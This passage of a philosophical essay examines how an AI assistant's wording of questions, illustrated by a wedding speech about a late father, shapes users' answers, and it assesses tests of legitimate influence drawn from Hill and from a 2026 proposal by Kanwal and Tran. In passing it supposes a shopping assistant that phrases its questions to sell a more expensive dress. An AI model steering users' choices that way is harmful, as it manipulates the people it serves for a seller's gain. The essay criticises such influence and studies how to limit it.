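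Bratman concedes that his first argument for this view is inconclusive. Someone could hold that a plan settles a matter only while the person still thinks the reasons strongly favour it, and the young man never thought that. He therefore adds a comparison with people who act together. A person who follows through on a plan relies on their earlier and later decisions to fit together, somewhat as members of a group rely on one another.

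The user's authority over their own speech is a good reason to follow the answer, but it doesn't show that the user alone decided. The assistant could reasonably have asked either "Would you like to honour your father in the speech?" or "Should I keep the speech light, or talk about losing your father?" If the same user would have said yes to the first and "keep it light" to the second, the assistant's choice of wording partly determined the answer.

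Every decision depends partly on accidents. Hill imagines a woman who has just moved to a new city and decides she wants a dog after an energetic walk with a friend's dog. If she had joined a gym shortly before, she might have decided she didn't need more exercise. It would be odd to conclude that the decision to get a dog was not really hers.

The assistant's wording differs from such an accident because someone can control it and use it on a very large number of people. Suppose that 60% of undecided users would mention a late parent after one wording and 40% after another. The choice of wording then determines whether at least a fifth of them mention the parent, although none of them could tell that it had. The assistant's developer therefore can't truthfully say that the users alone decided what went into their speeches, though this doesn't entitle the assistant to overrule anyone's answer.

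### Tests of a legitimate answer

A natural test is to reword the question and see whether the answer changes, which can expose a mistake. Hill agrees with economists that it is irrational to accept a treatment that cures 80% of patients and refuse one that fails 20% of them, because the two are identical. But she thinks many changes of mind are not mistakes. Many people prefer money to a fancy pen, but more people choose the fancy pen when a cheap pen is also on offer. In her view, the comparison gives them a reasonable basis for an unimportant choice. Similarly, the two questions about the father draw attention to different things the user cares about, so the answers can differ without either being wrong.

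A stable answer doesn't prove much either. Users may repeat an earlier answer to be consistent, as the participants in the noise experiments may have done. Every wording of the question also mentions the father, so a user who would feel guilty about saying no will say yes every time, although they would have been content if nobody had mentioned him.

The question should also leave the user free to decline, for example by ending with "or I can decide". But to someone who has just read a question about their dead father, answering "I don't mind" may feel like a statement about how much he mattered. And if the user does decline, the assistant still has to write the speech one way or the other.

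Another requirement is that the asker should gain nothing from either answer. This would rule out a shopping assistant that words its questions to sell the more expensive dress. But someone with no interest in the answer can still influence it through the order of the options or a careless phrase, and having an interest doesn't always make a question improper. The sister cares a great deal about what goes into the speech, and she would be a very good person to do the asking.

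The most ambitious test is whether the user would endorse the result on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) includes a version of this test in a broader proposal. It argues that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so developers should govern this influence instead of trying only to satisfy existing preferences. In its model, the user's preferences at time t, θ_t, can change along with the world and the user's beliefs. The changes depend on the assistant's action, a_t, and on the "interaction structure", m_t, which includes how the assistant frames options and asks for input. Unlike in the model of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, a question can therefore change what the user wants.

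Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints on an assistant that is trying to make someone better off. It should not:

- cause too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values;
- lead to a result that the person later rejects;
- shift their preferences too far or too fast;
- make their factual beliefs less accurate;
- close off their options while it is unsure what they want.

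They write the constraint about later endorsement as

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, and D_refl measures how dissatisfied they are with τ according to those preferences. This dissatisfaction must not exceed a tolerance, ε.

This test would identify a user who regrets the speech, but the question may have helped to form θ_T. A user who says yes, works on the passage about their father and sees the guests moved by it will probably be glad. If the question had used the other wording, the same user might have given a funny speech, heard the room laugh, and been just as glad. In either case the user would approve of the events that shaped their later view, so the test can't be used to choose between the two outcomes. The result also depends on when the user looks back, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge.

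Their limit on influence is supposed to help with this. It compares the user's expected preferences under the assistant's policy, π, with those under some baseline policy, π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

The distance d between the two must stay below one limit at every moment, and its total over time must stay below another. But the result depends heavily on the baseline. Almost any effective question about the father counts as influence if the baseline is an assistant that never mentions him, but the same question may not count if the baseline is a tactful friend who would have brought him up anyway. Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline varies with context, and suggest that in education it might be a human tutor.

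The formula also compares averages, which can hide influence. For example, a preference for mentioning the father might count as +1, a preference against it as −1, and no preference as 0. If the assistant tosses a coin to choose between a wording that always makes an undecided user say yes and one that always makes them say no, the expected preference is 0, the same as if the assistant had never asked. The measured influence is therefore zero, even though the wording determined the user's answer every time.

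Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a starting point and report no experiments. They leave open how to measure preferences, where to set the limits and which baseline to use, and they accept that other constraints are possible. They also say that intervention may be necessary where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. A critic could reasonably worry about who would decide which preferences need changing. But a very strict rule is no better. Kanwal and Tran discuss an earlier proposal to allow only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person might come to hold. Doing nothing always passes this test, so the rule would often recommend it, which wouldn't help a user who needs a speech by Saturday.

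They also suggest that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, which seems sensible. A mathematical limit on influence is hardly necessary for a single question about a wedding speech, but it might be for an assistant that someone consults every day for years.

The question that kept the couple at home would probably pass most of these tests. Other wordings would have had the same effect, the couple could have ignored it, and the person who asked had no obvious stake in what they did. They may well have endorsed their decision later. It is still hard to say whether being asked helped them. The tests are better at detecting manipulation than at showing whether a question was worth asking.

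### Choosing what to ask about

All these tests apply to a question that the assistant has already chosen. It could have asked about the father, the sister's first marriage, the groom's family or the length of the speech. To decide to ask about the father, it needs some idea of what is likely to matter to this user, which is what it is trying to find out.

A broader question, such as "What matters most to you in this speech?", may still influence the answer. The user can answer only with what comes to mind, and "matters most" may bring serious subjects to mind more readily than funny ones. Asking first which subjects the user would like to discuss doesn't avoid the problem, because the assistant has to choose the wording of that question too. However many questions it adds, the first one reflects a judgement that the user didn't make.

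Hill makes the related point that people don't start ordinary choices with a fixed list of options. She had never thought of a health-club membership and a theatre subscription as alternatives until she wrote her paper, although both are ways to spend a weekend evening. The options she considers depend on how she happens to group things, which advertisements and friends can influence.

Calculating the value of information doesn't avoid this problem, because the calculation depends on the same judgement. The question about the father was worth 3 only because the assistant assumed the wrong speech would be 6 points worse than the right one. If it had assumed both would be equally good, the question would have been worth nothing and the assistant would not have asked it.

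In practice the regress ends when somebody uses their judgement, as a friend would, so a good question can give the user most of the decision but never all of it. For an AI assistant, much of that judgement comes from its developers. Likewise, in Kanwal and Tran's model, the assistant's policy determines its actions, but designers and institutions determine the interaction structure.

Hill reaches a similar conclusion about governments. Some default or description is always in place, so there is no pure way to respect people's choices. She infers that respecting what people "really want" should not override a society's other legitimate aims. Applying this to an assistant would be risky because its developer has commercial aims of its own. Even without a neutral wording, some wordings are worse than others, such as a question that falsely states that guests expect a tribute. But Hill admits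 that her account doesn't yet include a way to tell when people are better off. An assistant would need one to choose between two honest wordings that lead the same user to opposite, equally sincere answers.
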